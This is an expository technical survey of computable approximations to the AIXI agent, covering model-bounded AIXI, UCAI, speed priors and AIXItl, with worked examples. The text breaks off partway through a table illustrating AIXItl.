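# Computable approximations to AIXI: how they are built, when they converge, and what they can model

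## What is being approximated: AIXI and the meaning of "approximation"

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a general-purpose learning agent. The agent initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, combined sequential decision theory, which deals with action under known probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which deals with prediction when the probabilities are unknown. No computer can carry out the resulting definition, so researchers use computable approximations. Some of these can be run, while others can only be written down as algorithms, and they differ considerably in which properties of AIXI they preserve.

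### The agent and its environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. In a series of chess games, each cycle is one move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward is 1 when the agent wins a game and 0 otherwise. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action, and its value is the expected future reward, given a history and a belief about the environment.

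Hutter assumes that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and that rewards are non-negative and bounded. He does not assume that situations recur. An agent whose percepts are video images, for example, will almost never see the same image twice, so it cannot rely on a record of what happened the last time it was in the same state.

If the agent knows the probability of every percept, it can find its best action by looking ahead. It lists the possible percepts after each action, the possible next actions after each percept, and so on up to the last cycle whose reward it counts. The number of future cycles whose rewards it counts is called the horizon. Working back from the end, the agent takes the maximum over actions and the probability-weighted average over percepts. These two operations must alternate because the agent chooses its second action only after seeing the first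 percept. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

### Belief as a sum over programs

AIXI keeps the look-ahead but replaces the known probabilities with a belief over programs. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can simulate any other such computer, given the right program. Each environment program reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. A program of L bits has weight 2^(-L), the chance that L fair coin flips produce it. Shorter programs therefore weigh more, but every program that fits the history has some weight.

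The weighted sum over all these programs is the universal mixture, written ξ. For a given sequence of actions, the probability ξ assigns to a sequence of percepts is the total weight of the programs that print exactly those percepts in response. Learning from a new percept only requires dropping every program that would have printed something else, which raises the remaining programs' shares of the total weight.

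ξ is a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. The missing probability belongs to programs that reproduce the history and then either stop or run forever without printing anything more. ξ can be rescaled so that the sum equals the history's probability, but Hutter notes that the rescaled version loses a useful computational property: a program can no longer approximate it steadily from below.

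The case for this belief rests on a convergence theorem. If the true environment follows a computable probability distribution, the predictions of ξ approach the true probabilities. The total expected squared error over all time stays below a constant plus ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that distribution. If that program is 100 bits long, the bound is about 69 plus the constant. The theorem covers only the history that actually occurs, so an agent may stay wrong indefinitely about the effects of actions it never takes.

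### The formula

Write *a* for actions, *e* for percepts, *r* for the reward inside a percept, *m* for the last cycle that counts and ℓ(q) for the length of program q. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output the whole sequence of percepts when given the whole sequence of actions, past and imagined. The bracket before it is the total reward along that imagined future. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax look-ahead, and the "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest result. A proper expected value would also require dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the history so far.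 Hutter omits this step because the divisor is the same for every action and so cannot change the choice.

A small case shows the parts at work. An agent can go Left or Right, and only three environment programs exist.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 8/13 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/13 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/13 | 0.4 | 1 in the first cycle, 0 afterwards |

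Looking one step ahead, the agent expects a reward of 0.4 from Left and 4/13 + 1/13 = 5/13, or about 0.385, from Right, so it goes Left. Left gives the same reward under all three programs, so the agent learns nothing from it. With a horizon of one, it will therefore go Left in every later cycle.

With a horizon of two, the best first action changes from Left to Right. Going Left first yields 0.4 and no information, and the best second action yields another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If the agent goes Right first, then with probability 8/13 it receives 0, knows that A is the environment, and goes Left for 0.4. With probability 5/13 it receives 1, which rules out A and leaves B and C with posterior weights of 4/5 and 1/5. Right is then worth 0.8 against 0.4 for Left, so the agent goes Right again. The expected total is 8/13 × 0.4 + 5/13 × 1.8, or about 0.94. The agent explores because what it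 learns from the first action improves its choice of the second, although the formula has no separate term that rewards curiosity.

The example also shows a weakness in AIXI, which is that its behavior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. On a different machine, program C might take 2 bits and program A 5, and the agent would then choose Right at once. Hutter considers this choice minor, because switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a constant. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis, proves that unlucky choices make AIXI misbehave drastically.

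### How far ahead, and how good

The horizon is the only setting that AIXI's definition leaves open. If the agent's lifetime is known, the horizon can be the end of that lifetime. Otherwise, the usual approach is to discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t cycles away by γ^t for some γ below 1. Leike defines the effective horizon of a discount as the number of cycles after which only a fraction ε of the total discount weight is left. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 459 cycles, and an agent that ignores everything later loses at most 0.01 in value on a scale from 0 to 1.

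An infinite horizon without discounting can leave an agent with no reward at all, as an example from Hutter shows. An agent earns nothing while it works, but after √l consecutive days of work it may take l days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1. An agent with a long finite life works for a while and then takes its holiday. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and its total reward is 0. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly.

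By construction, AIXI has the highest value of any policy when value is measured by the mixture ξ. Whether it is also optimal in a sense that does not refer to ξ is a harder question. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, with the roles of the two actions swapped between them. Whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, it fails completely in one of the two. Hutter settled for Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The agent being approximated is therefore optimal relative to a particular belief, and the same qualification applies to its approximations.

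### Why no computer can evaluate it

The innermost sum of the formula runs over all programs that print a given sequence of percepts. Finding them requires running the programs and waiting. Some print the sequence late and some never do, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A partial remedy is to run all programs in parallel, a few steps each in turn, and add a program's weight to the sum as soon as it has printed the sequence. The sum then rises towards its true value, but we can never stop and be sure that it is close, because a short program that has not yet printed the sequence could still do so and add a large weight.

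Suppose program A in the case above is slow. While only B and C have produced output, Right scores 5/32 and Left scores 0.4 × 5/32 = 2/32, so Right looks far better. When A produces output, Left rises to 0.4 × 13/32 = 5.2/32 and overtakes Right, which could not have been predicted from the earlier scores.

Computability theory has names for these grades of difficulty. A quantity is computable if some program can print it to any requested precision and then halt. For example, the total on a shop receipt is computable because a program can add up the items and halt.

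A quantity is lower semicomputable (Hutter's word is "enumerable") if a program can approach it from below, even if no program can compute a bound on the remaining error. Similarly, a collector's count of the beetle species in a forest never falls and is always a safe minimum, but no day's catch can show that the count is complete. The weight that ξ gives to a sequence of percepts is lower semicomputable.

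A quantity is limit computable if some program's successive guesses eventually reach it, with no signal that they have done so. For example, suppose we guess which of two forests holds more beetle species by comparing the number found so far in each. The lead may change several times, but if one forest is richer, the guess will eventually be right and stay right, though nobody will be able to tell when this has happened. A prediction made with ξ is limit computable because it is the ratio of two rising sums, and its estimates can move in either direction.

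Leike treats limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because a limit computable quantity has an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment for its current answer and whose answers converge if it keeps running. Hutter held that AIXI's action meets this standard, with outputs that converge to the correct action, though far too slowly for practical use. This claim may fail when two actions have exactly the same value, because the estimates may keep changing which one ranks higher. Leike identifies such ties as the obstacle to computing AIXI's exact action even in the limit.

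### Proofs, and what they cannot reach

One family of stand-ins for AIXI uses mathematical proof to decide which programs to trust. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of inference. The axioms and rules together make up an axiom system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard one for whole numbers. A program can check a proof by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. It can also search for proofs by generating every string of symbols up to some length and keeping the ones that pass the check. This search can also cover statements about programs, because a program and the steps of its computation can be encoded as numbers. "Program p never prints a number above 10" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

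Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent axiom system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. This follows from Turing's result that no general method can decide whether a program halts. If such a system proved every true statement of the form "program p never halts", one could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never does, since either the program would halt or the search would succeed. The search could not find such a proof for a program that halts, because basic arithmetic suffices to prove that the program halts, and the system would then contradict itself. So some program runs forever although the system cannot prove it. Adding the missing statement as an axiom produces a stronger system, but that system also leaves some true statements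 unprovable. A proof search can therefore miss true statements about how programs behave, however long it runs.

### Four things "approximating AIXI" can mean

Under the strictest reading, an approximation's choice after each history should settle on AIXI's choice as the approximation receives more time and memory. Hutter makes this claim for AIXItl, his agent that runs all policies up to a given length and time bound for which it has found a certain proof, and then follows the one with the highest estimate of its own value. The claim concerns the limit in which both bounds go to infinity, so it implies nothing about any particular finite budget. Small errors in the estimates can also change the action. In the three-program case with a horizon of one, Left beats Right by about 0.015, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the choice.

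Approximation can instead mean achieving nearly the same value. Leike calls a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value after every history. For ε = 0.02, either choice by the one-step agent would be ε-optimal. The condition covers every history because a policy may be within ε at the start and still do badly later, in situations too improbable to have much effect on the original average. Leike requires only a nearly best action, which avoids the problem of ties and gives ε-optimal versions of AIXI that are limit computable.

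An approximation may also be designed to perform at least as well as other agents with the same resource limits. At finite bounds, AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well as any agent of at most l bits and t steps per cycle whose value estimates have a short enough proof of soundness. Performance is measured using the agents' own estimates. AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order of t · 2^l. The guarantee does not bound AIXItl's distance from AIXI, and it is weak when the competing agents are weak. If every agent within the bounds plays poor chess, AIXItl may play poor chess too and still satisfy the theorem.

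Finally, an agent can mix over environments and look ahead as AIXI does, but consider only a class of environments small enough to handle. Hutter suggests scaling AIXI down this way, with more restricted forms of ξ, much as statisticians scaled Solomonoff's induction down to the minimum description length principle, a working method for choosing between models of data. Within such a class, the results can be better than any known for AIXI itself. One example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and no mistake is permanent. Hutter reports that the mixture agent's average reward in this class converges to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Outside its class, the agent has no such guarantee, and more computing time does not help, because the true environment has weight zero in its mixture.

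## Bounding the environment models by time and length

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to keep its look-ahead and shorten the list of environment programs. Hutter's model-bounded AIXI does this by admitting only models of at most l bits that finish their computation within t steps. The list is then finite and each model's running time is bounded, so a computer can evaluate the whole formula.

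### The bounded mixture

AIXI's formula sums over programs that print percepts. The bounded version sums over models ρ that compute the probability of a sequence of percepts, given the actions:

$$\xi^{t,l}(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}) := \sum_{\rho\,:\;\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

Here ℓ(ρ) is the length of the model and t(ρ) its computation time. As l and t go to infinity, the sum tends to the full mixture ξ.

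No term in the sum is negative, so the bounded mixture is at least 2^(-ℓ(ρ)) times the probability under any admitted model ρ. Because of this property, called dominance, the convergence theorem for ξ also holds for the bounded mixture whenever the true environment is on the list. Hutter also expects, but does not prove, that the agent outperforms any agent that plans with a single model from the list.

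The true environment need not be on the list, as long as some admitted model approximates it well. A short model can do this by learning. For example, writing down a coin's bias to 100 decimal places takes more than 300 bits, but a very short program can estimate the bias from the tosses so far as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), and its predictions approach the right probability. Hutter thinks moderate bounds suffice for many problems of prediction, classification and function minimisation. He is less confident about games, where the environment contains another player whose moves may be hard to compute, and about physical systems such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

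The agent can fail abruptly when no admitted model fits its observations. Suppose that programs A, B and C from the earlier example have lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and that C is the true environment. Right then gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and 0 afterwards, while Left always gives 0.4. With l = 5 and a horizon of two, the agent goes Right twice and receives 1, then 0. Only C fits these rewards, so the agent goes Left from then on. With l = 3, program C is missing. The agent still goes Right twice, but the 0 in the second cycle contradicts B, the only model left. Every action then scores zero, and the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them. Including a model of pure chance would ensure that one model always remains, because no observation contradicts it, but it would not help the agent choose either.

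Increasing the bounds eventually fixes such failures, but, as with ξ itself, nobody can tell from a given l and t how much weight is still missing.

### The cost of one action

Let the agent have |A| actions, |E| possible percepts and a horizon of h cycles. The look-ahead covers every sequence of h actions and h percepts, and there are |A|^h · |E|^h of these. For each sequence the agent needs the value of the mixture, so it runs up to 2^l models for up to t steps each. A straightforward implementation does extra work. An arbitrary program of at most l bits need not output numbers that behave like probabilities, and turning it into a proper model takes |E| · k evaluations in cycle k. According to Hutter, an optimised version avoids this factor, and the time per action is

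$$O\left(|A|^{h}\cdot|E|^{h}\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t\right)$$

With two possible actions, two possible percepts, a horizon of 10, l = 20 and t = 1,000, this comes to 2^10 · 2^10 · 2^20 · 1,000, or about 10^15 steps. A processor that performs a billion steps per second would need almost 13 days to compute one action. Each extra bit of model length doubles the number of steps, and each extra cycle of horizon quadruples it. If a percept is one byte, with 256 possible values, the same agent needs about 10^36 steps.

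An agent that already knows the true model and plans by the same exhaustive look-ahead needs at least |A|^h · |E|^h · t steps. Model-bounded AIXI therefore takes about 2^l times as long, but it does not need to be given the model. Hutter considers this result uninteresting in practice because it compares the agent only with agents that plan by brute force.

In his chess example, model-bounded AIXI given 2^l · t steps is superior to any brute-force player that takes t steps, but a brute-force player with a reasonable t is very poor. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six half-moves ahead means examining 30^6, or about 730 million, lines of play. If the only reward comes from winning, this search can distinguish between moves only when the game may end within those six half-moves. The result does not cover good chess programs, which skip most lines and estimate the value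 of unfinished positions instead of searching exhaustively. The bounds l and t limit the agent's models of the world but do not improve its planning.

The models also start from scratch in every cycle. If t is 1,000, a model that must first read the whole history runs out of time once the history exceeds 1,000 symbols. Hutter doubts that any practically interesting AI system works like this. The construction does better where planning is trivial. In predicting a binary sequence one bit ahead, the comparison covers every prediction algorithm of at most l bits and t/2 steps that starts from scratch each time. For agents in general, Hutter switched to selecting policies instead of models, which led to AIXItl.

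### Models that always halt

The time bound is needed because some programs never reply, and the length bound because there are infinitely many programs. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) drops both bounds and handles the two difficulties separately. Its agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), plans as AIXI does but admits only models written in a language whose programs always terminate. The main examples are typed lambda calculi, small formal languages in which every function has declared input and output types. In many of them, the typing rules prevent endless loops. The interaction with the agent may still go on forever, as long as each reply arrives after finitely many steps.

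Once every program halts, the agent can approximate the infinite sum by running the programs in order of length and adding up their contributions, because the total weight of the programs it has not yet run shrinks towards zero. In the three-program example with a horizon of one, Left scores 0.1625 and Right 0.15625. Suppose many more programs exist, with rewards between 0 and 1. As soon as the programs not yet run have a total weight below the gap between the two scores, they can no longer reverse the order, so the agent can stop, whereas AIXI can never stop in this way.

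The sums are real numbers with infinitely many digits, so Katayama uses exact real arithmetic. The agent represents each number as an endless stream of digits and computes more of them only when a later step needs them (lazy evaluation). Ordinary binary digits do not work for this. For example, 0.010101… (one third) plus 0.001010… (one sixth) is one half, which can be written as 0.1000… or 0.0111…, and the agent cannot tell from any finite number of input digits whether the sum should begin with 1 or 0. Katayama therefore also allows the digit −1, which lets the agent output a 1 and subtract from it later. The agent can then compute the value of each action to any precision.

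Choosing the best action is harder, because a digit-by-digit comparison of two equal numbers never ends. To prevent ties, Katayama changes the weight of each program q from 2^(-ℓ(q)) to 2^(-ℓ(q)) · (1 − δ · d(q)), where δ is tiny, for example 2^(-64), and d(q) is a random number between 0 and 1. For each action b, the proof uses a program that reproduces the history so far, then gives the highest reward forever if the agent now chooses b and the lowest reward forever otherwise. The program's random weight therefore adds more to b's value than to any other action's, and the probability that two values coincide is zero. So UCAI can compute its exact action with probability 1.

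One equation in this proof is wrong. It moves all the later maximisations in front of the sums over percepts, which replaces a plan that reacts to percepts with a fixed list of actions. This changes the answer in the three-program example with a horizon of two. The best fixed list that begins with Right is worth about 0.78, which is less than the 0.8 from going Left twice. But an agent that can react to the first percept expects 0.94 from going Right. The theorem still holds, because only finitely many reactive plans fit within the horizon and the argument from the special programs applies to every pair of them.

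Breaking ties this way takes a lot of computation. If two actions had exactly equal values under the original weights, their new values differ by at most 2^(-64). To tell them apart, the agent has to examine every program of up to about 64 bits, and there may be as many as 2^64 of these (about 1.8 × 10^19).

Katayama calls UCAI more powerful than AIXItl because its language can express any Turing machine with any timeout and has no limit on program length. The "AIXItl" in this comparison is model-bounded AIXI, which limits the length and running time of environment programs, whereas Hutter's AIXItl limits policies. Katayama's claim is correct about the range of environments that UCAI and model-bounded AIXI can model. A terminating program can run any Turing machine for t steps and then stop, so UCAI's mixture contains a counterpart of every deterministic model within the bounds, along with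 many models outside them. The claim does not concern how well either agent performs in a given time, so it does not challenge the guarantee for Hutter's AIXItl.

Katayama gives no bound on UCAI's running time, but argues that it is efficient because lazy evaluation skips long programs whenever short ones already decide the choice. An agent with a deadline can compare the digits it has computed and pick at random among the actions that are still tied. But a program that always halts may still take extremely long. In Agda, a terminating language that Katayama mentions, a few lines define the Ackermann function, whose value for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A model could count up to that number before each reply. Such a program is short and therefore has a large weight, so the agent may be unable to settle even the leading digits without it, whereas a timeout would remove it. Rathi (2022), in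 *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, also judges UCAI impractical because the computation it requires still grows exponentially with the size of the models it needs.

Katayama argues that little is lost by giving up languages that can express every computation. The physical world can simulate a Turing machine, but it does so over many cycles, with the tape as part of the environment, and it need not finish the computation before the next percept. This is a reasonable defence for physical environments, but any language in which every program terminates leaves out some computable environments that always produce a next percept.

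### Penalising slow programs

A speed prior excludes no program that eventually replies, but it gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, began with a postulate: the total probability of all data that take longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His definition uses a procedure called FAST, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the previous one and has half its probability. The speed prior of a string x is

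$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) := \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, this definition gives each program a weight of 2^(-2ℓ(p)) divided by the number of steps it needs to print x. They propose a variant, S_Kt, in which the weight is 2^(-ℓ(p)) divided by the number of steps. Under S_Kt, doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. Under S_Fast, one extra bit costs as much as quadrupling the running time. Three programs that print the same string would have these weights:

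| Program | Full mixture | Cutoff at 20 bits and 2^10 steps | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits, 2^20 steps | 2^(-10) | 0 | 2^(-30) | 2^(-40) |
| 20 bits, 2^10 steps | 2^(-20) | 2^(-20) | 2^(-30) | 2^(-50) |
| 30 bits, 2^7 steps | 2^(-30) | 0 | 2^(-37) | 2^(-67) |

Despite its name, S_Fast gives the short, slow program about a thousand times the weight of the 20-bit one, while S_Kt gives them equal weight. But under both priors, programs much slower than the fastest program for a sequence contribute a share that approaches zero as the sequence grows.

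Filan and colleagues study prediction without actions, in which a predictor sees a sequence of bits and forecasts the next one. They assume that the sequence comes from a probability distribution that some program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the sequence's length. Let L_n be the expected loss over n bits of a predictor that knows this distribution. The expected loss of the S_Kt predictor exceeds L_n by at most

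$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n D_n}\,,\qquad D_n=O(\log n)$$

Since the loss per bit is at most 1, the excess is at most of order √(n log n). For a deterministic sequence, the informed predictor makes no errors, so the S_Kt predictor makes at most 2D_n. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. Then D_n is at most 100 · ln 2 + 2 · ln n, which allows about 194 errors in the first million bits. The same calculation for the full mixture omits the running time and allows about 139 errors, so the time penalty reduces accuracy only slightly in this case.

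Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for S_Fast only on deterministic sequences. On random sequences, the doubled penalty on length makes the bound too weak. Encoding n fair coin tosses takes about n bits, so their method guarantees the outcome a weight of only about 2^(-2n), compared with its true probability of 2^(-n). The resulting bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to n and so guarantees nothing. They suspect that S_Fast predicts worse on random sequences but have not proved it.

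Schmidhuber accepts the speed prior's bias against chance as a prediction about physics. If the universe is a sample from the speed prior, events that look random, such as neutron decay, follow the output of a short, fast program, and he proposes looking for it. He concedes that there is no evidence for such a program so far. A speed prior therefore makes an assumption about the world as well as making prediction computable.

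Running FAST for k phases and adding up the contributions approximates either prior. The sum falls short by at most 2^(-k) for S_Fast and at most 2/(k + 1) for S_Kt, which gives more weight to long programs that finish quickly than S_Fast does. By these bounds, reducing the shortfall to 0.001 takes 10 phases and about 18,000 steps for S_Fast, but about 2,000 phases and around 2^2000 steps for S_Kt. For strings of n bits, Filan and colleagues obtain a computation time exponential in n for S_Fast and doubly exponential for S_Kt. If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, these times fall to polynomial and exponential, respectively.

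No polynomial-time algorithm computes either prior for all strings. If one existed, a program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the prior assigns lower probability. That sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a predictor using the prior could make only logarithmically many errors on it. But the predictor would err on every bit, which is a contradiction.

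### Choosing between a cutoff, a terminating language and a time penalty

The choice affects the agent's beliefs and the time needed to compute them, but not its planning. UCAI uses the same exhaustive look-ahead as model-bounded AIXI, and so would an agent that replaced ξ with a speed prior. The loss bounds for speed priors do not apply to such an agent's actions, because they cover only the sequence that actually occurs, as does the convergence theorem for ξ.

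The main advantage of a cutoff is that the amount of computation it needs is known before the agent runs, but its main disadvantage is that someone has to choose the bounds. Filan and colleagues illustrate this disadvantage with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It fixes a logarithmic bound on program length and a polynomial bound on running time, and predicts every distribution within those bounds in polynomial time. But for any polynomial chosen, some distributions need a larger one, and the method has no guarantee for these. S_Kt covers all polynomials at once, but no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it.

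A terminating language is most useful for theory. It shows that an agent with infinitely many models can have exactly computable actions, and Katayama recommends UCAI for research on the limits of computable AI. Without a bound on running time, the approach is of little use for building an agent.

A time penalty avoids both the arbitrary bounds and the short program that runs almost forever, but any real computation of a speed prior must still stop somewhere. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) limits the prior to programs of a fixed length, which makes it finitely computable but doesn't guarantee convergence to the full speed prior. Stopping FAST after a fixed number of phases is better, because the omitted part of the prior has a known bound that shrinks to zero as the number of phases grows. It also divides computation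 time better than separate limits on length and time. Thirty phases give a 10-bit program 2^20 steps and a 20-bit program 2^10 steps, and take about 6 × 10^10 steps in total. Separate limits that admit both programs must allow 20 bits and 2^20 steps, which takes about 10^12 steps in total. A time penalty with a limit on phases is therefore the most attractive way to restrict the models of an agent that has to run in practice, although the agent would still play chess by brute force.

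## AIXItl: selecting among policies with proven value estimates

Model-bounded AIXI can learn an unknown environment, but it plans by brute force. Hutter's second computable agent, AIXItl, searches through policies instead of environment models. It does no planning of its own, so any skill at planning has to come from the policies it searches. It is difficult to tell which policies are good, because no program can compute a policy's exact value under the universal mixture ξ.

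### From models to policies

Every AI system is a program that maps histories to actions, so a list of all programs of at most l bits contains every AI system up to that length. This includes systems that use shortcuts, such as chess programs that skip most lines of play. AIXItl runs the listed programs side by side, each for at most t steps per cycle, and takes the action of the program with the highest rating. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters eventually writing Shakespeare. The idea of running every program is old, and he regards the selection rule as the crucial new part.

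AIXItl takes about 2^l · t steps per cycle, far more than any single program it runs. An agent that took only t steps and still matched every other t-step agent would be better, but Hutter suspects there may be no such agent. He points to a similar limit in prediction, where no probability distribution computable within a given time dominates all others computable within that time.

Switching to policies also lets the programs keep intermediate results from one cycle to the next, which the models in model-bounded AIXI cannot do. A chess policy, for example, can store the lines of play it examined during the last move and spend its next t steps extending them.

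AIXItl may follow one policy in the opening of a chess game and another in the endgame. The endgame policy might have opened differently, so it cannot work out the position from its own proposals. Hutter therefore gives every policy the actions the agent took, along with the percepts. He keeps policies whose proposals differ from those actions, because the best policy for a later cycle may be among them.

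### Value claims and valid approximations

The natural rating for a policy p after a history H is its value under ξ:

$$V_k^{p}(H) := \sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ H} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$$

The sum covers all environment programs q that fit the history, and the rewards are those q returns when p chooses the actions from cycle k on. As in AIXI's formula, Hutter does not divide the sum by the total weight of these programs. The value is as hard to compute or approximate as AIXI's action.

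Hutter's solution is to make each policy estimate its own value. In every cycle, a policy has t steps to output an action and its value estimate, w_k. The l-bit limit on program length covers both the code that chooses actions and the code that estimates their value.

AIXItl cannot simply trust these claims. Some programs output an enormous number in every cycle next to an arbitrary action, and one of them would always win. AIXItl therefore admits a program p only if it finds a proof of the statement VA(p), short for "valid approximation":

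$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\;:\Leftrightarrow\; w_k^{p}(H)\le V_k^{p}(H)\ \text{ for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } H$$

VA(p) means that p's value estimate never exceeds the value of its policy. This must hold for every possible history, including those in which other policies chose the earlier actions. The condition permits underestimates of any size, and an estimate of 0 is always valid because rewards are never negative.

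A one-sided condition suits a value that programs can only approximate from below. A policy can run a few environment programs, add up their contributions and output the total as a valid estimate, even though it cannot compute how much is missing. This would not work if the value were divided by the total weight, because the policy could only approximate that weight from below too, and dividing by too small a number could push the estimate above the true value.

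AIXItl can choose the worse policy even when all the claims are valid, as the three-program example with a horizon of one shows. Suppose one policy goes Left, another goes Right, and both estimate their value by running the environment programs. If program A is too slow to finish within t steps, the Left policy claims a value of only 0.0625, though its true value is 0.1625. The Right policy claims its full value of 0.15625. Both claims are valid, and AIXItl goes Right because that claim is higher.

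Mathematical knowledge can raise a policy's claim without more computation. Hutter gives the example of a short but slow program that prints the digits of π. A longer program may print them much faster, and if the two are provably equivalent, a policy can use the fast one and still count the large weight of the short one. Similarly, if program A provably gives a reward of 0.4 for Left, the Left policy can claim 0.1625 without running A.

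A policy can also check its own value estimate in every cycle, either by constructing a proof for the current history or by calculating the estimate in a way that makes its validity obvious. If the check fails, the policy outputs an estimate of 0. Hutter notes that VA(p) is then easy to prove, because the proof only has to show that the program contains such a check.

### The nine steps

AIXItl has three settings: the length bound l, the time bound t and the proof-length bound n. The first four steps take place once, before the agent acts.

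1. Generate all 2^n binary strings of length n and read each one as a proof in the chosen axiom system. Keep every program p for which some string is a correct proof of VA(p).
2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Attach a timer to each remaining program. If the program does not output a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, the timer stops it and substitutes a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
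4. Set the cycle counter to 1.
5. Give every program the history so far and run it, continuing from where it stopped in the previous cycle. Write its claim and action on a separate tape, where they do not affect the environment.
6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Take that program's action.
8. Receive the next percept from the environment.
9. Add 1 to the cycle counter and return to step 5.

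AIXItl does all of its proof search in step 1, because a proof of VA(p) covers every history and no further proofs are needed while it acts. Every admitted program keeps running whether or not AIXItl follows it, so AIXItl can still select a program that it has passed over in many consecutive cycles.

In a 2001 version of the algorithm, Hutter assigned a claim of minus infinity, instead of 0, to any program that ran out of time. The difference matters only when no program has a claim above 0. If timed-out programs get 0, one can tie with a program that finished but could not justify a positive claim, and AIXItl may take the timed-out program's arbitrary action. With minus infinity, AIXItl always selects the program that finished.

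### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter compares agents by means of an "effective intelligence order". A program p is effectively more or equally intelligent than a program p′ if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history:

$$p\succeq^{c}p'\;:\Leftrightarrow\; w_k^{p}(H)\ge w_k^{p'}(H)\ \text{ for every } k \text{ and } H$$

The order is partial, so some pairs of programs are unranked. If one chess program gives higher value estimates in openings and another gives higher ones in endgames, neither ranks above the other. A search can refute a ranking by finding one history that violates it, but no general method can confirm every true ranking, because there are infinitely many histories to check.

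The theorem, which is Theorem 14 in the 2003 text, covers every program p that meets three conditions. Its length is at most l bits, its computation time is at most t steps per cycle, and VA(p) has a proof of length at most n. AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every such p. The agent depends on l, t and n but not on p, and it has the following costs:

$$\text{setup time}=O(n^2\cdot 2^{n}),\qquad \text{time per cycle}=O(2^{l}\cdot t),\qquad \text{program size}=O(\log(l\cdot t\cdot n))$$

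Any program that meets the conditions passes the first three steps unchanged, so it is on the list in every cycle. AIXItl's own value estimate is the highest on the list, so it is at least as high as that program's.

The theorem therefore compares claims, not AIXItl's actual reward or its value under ξ. A valid claim guarantees value under ξ to an agent that follows the same policy until the last cycle, but AIXItl may follow a different policy in every cycle.

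### How AIXItl can earn less than it claims

This example, which is not Hutter's, shows how far a claimed value can differ from the actual reward. A single environment program has all the weight, set to 1, so a policy's value is the reward it will collect. The agent lives for three cycles. It can gather berries, which gives a reward of 2 in any cycle, or grow a crop by planting in cycle 1, tending in cycle 2 and harvesting in cycle 3. The harvest gives a reward of 10, but planting and tending give none, and an untended crop dies.

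The two policies on the list are a crop policy, which plants, tends and harvests, and a berry policy, which always gathers. In cycle 1, the crop policy's estimate is 10, which equals its true value. In cycle 2, its true value is still 10, but its estimator finds only 1 within the time limit. This estimate is still valid because it does not exceed the true value. The berry policy's estimate always equals the amount it can still collect.

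| Cycle | Crop policy's claim | Berry policy's claim | AIXItl's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Plant | 0 |
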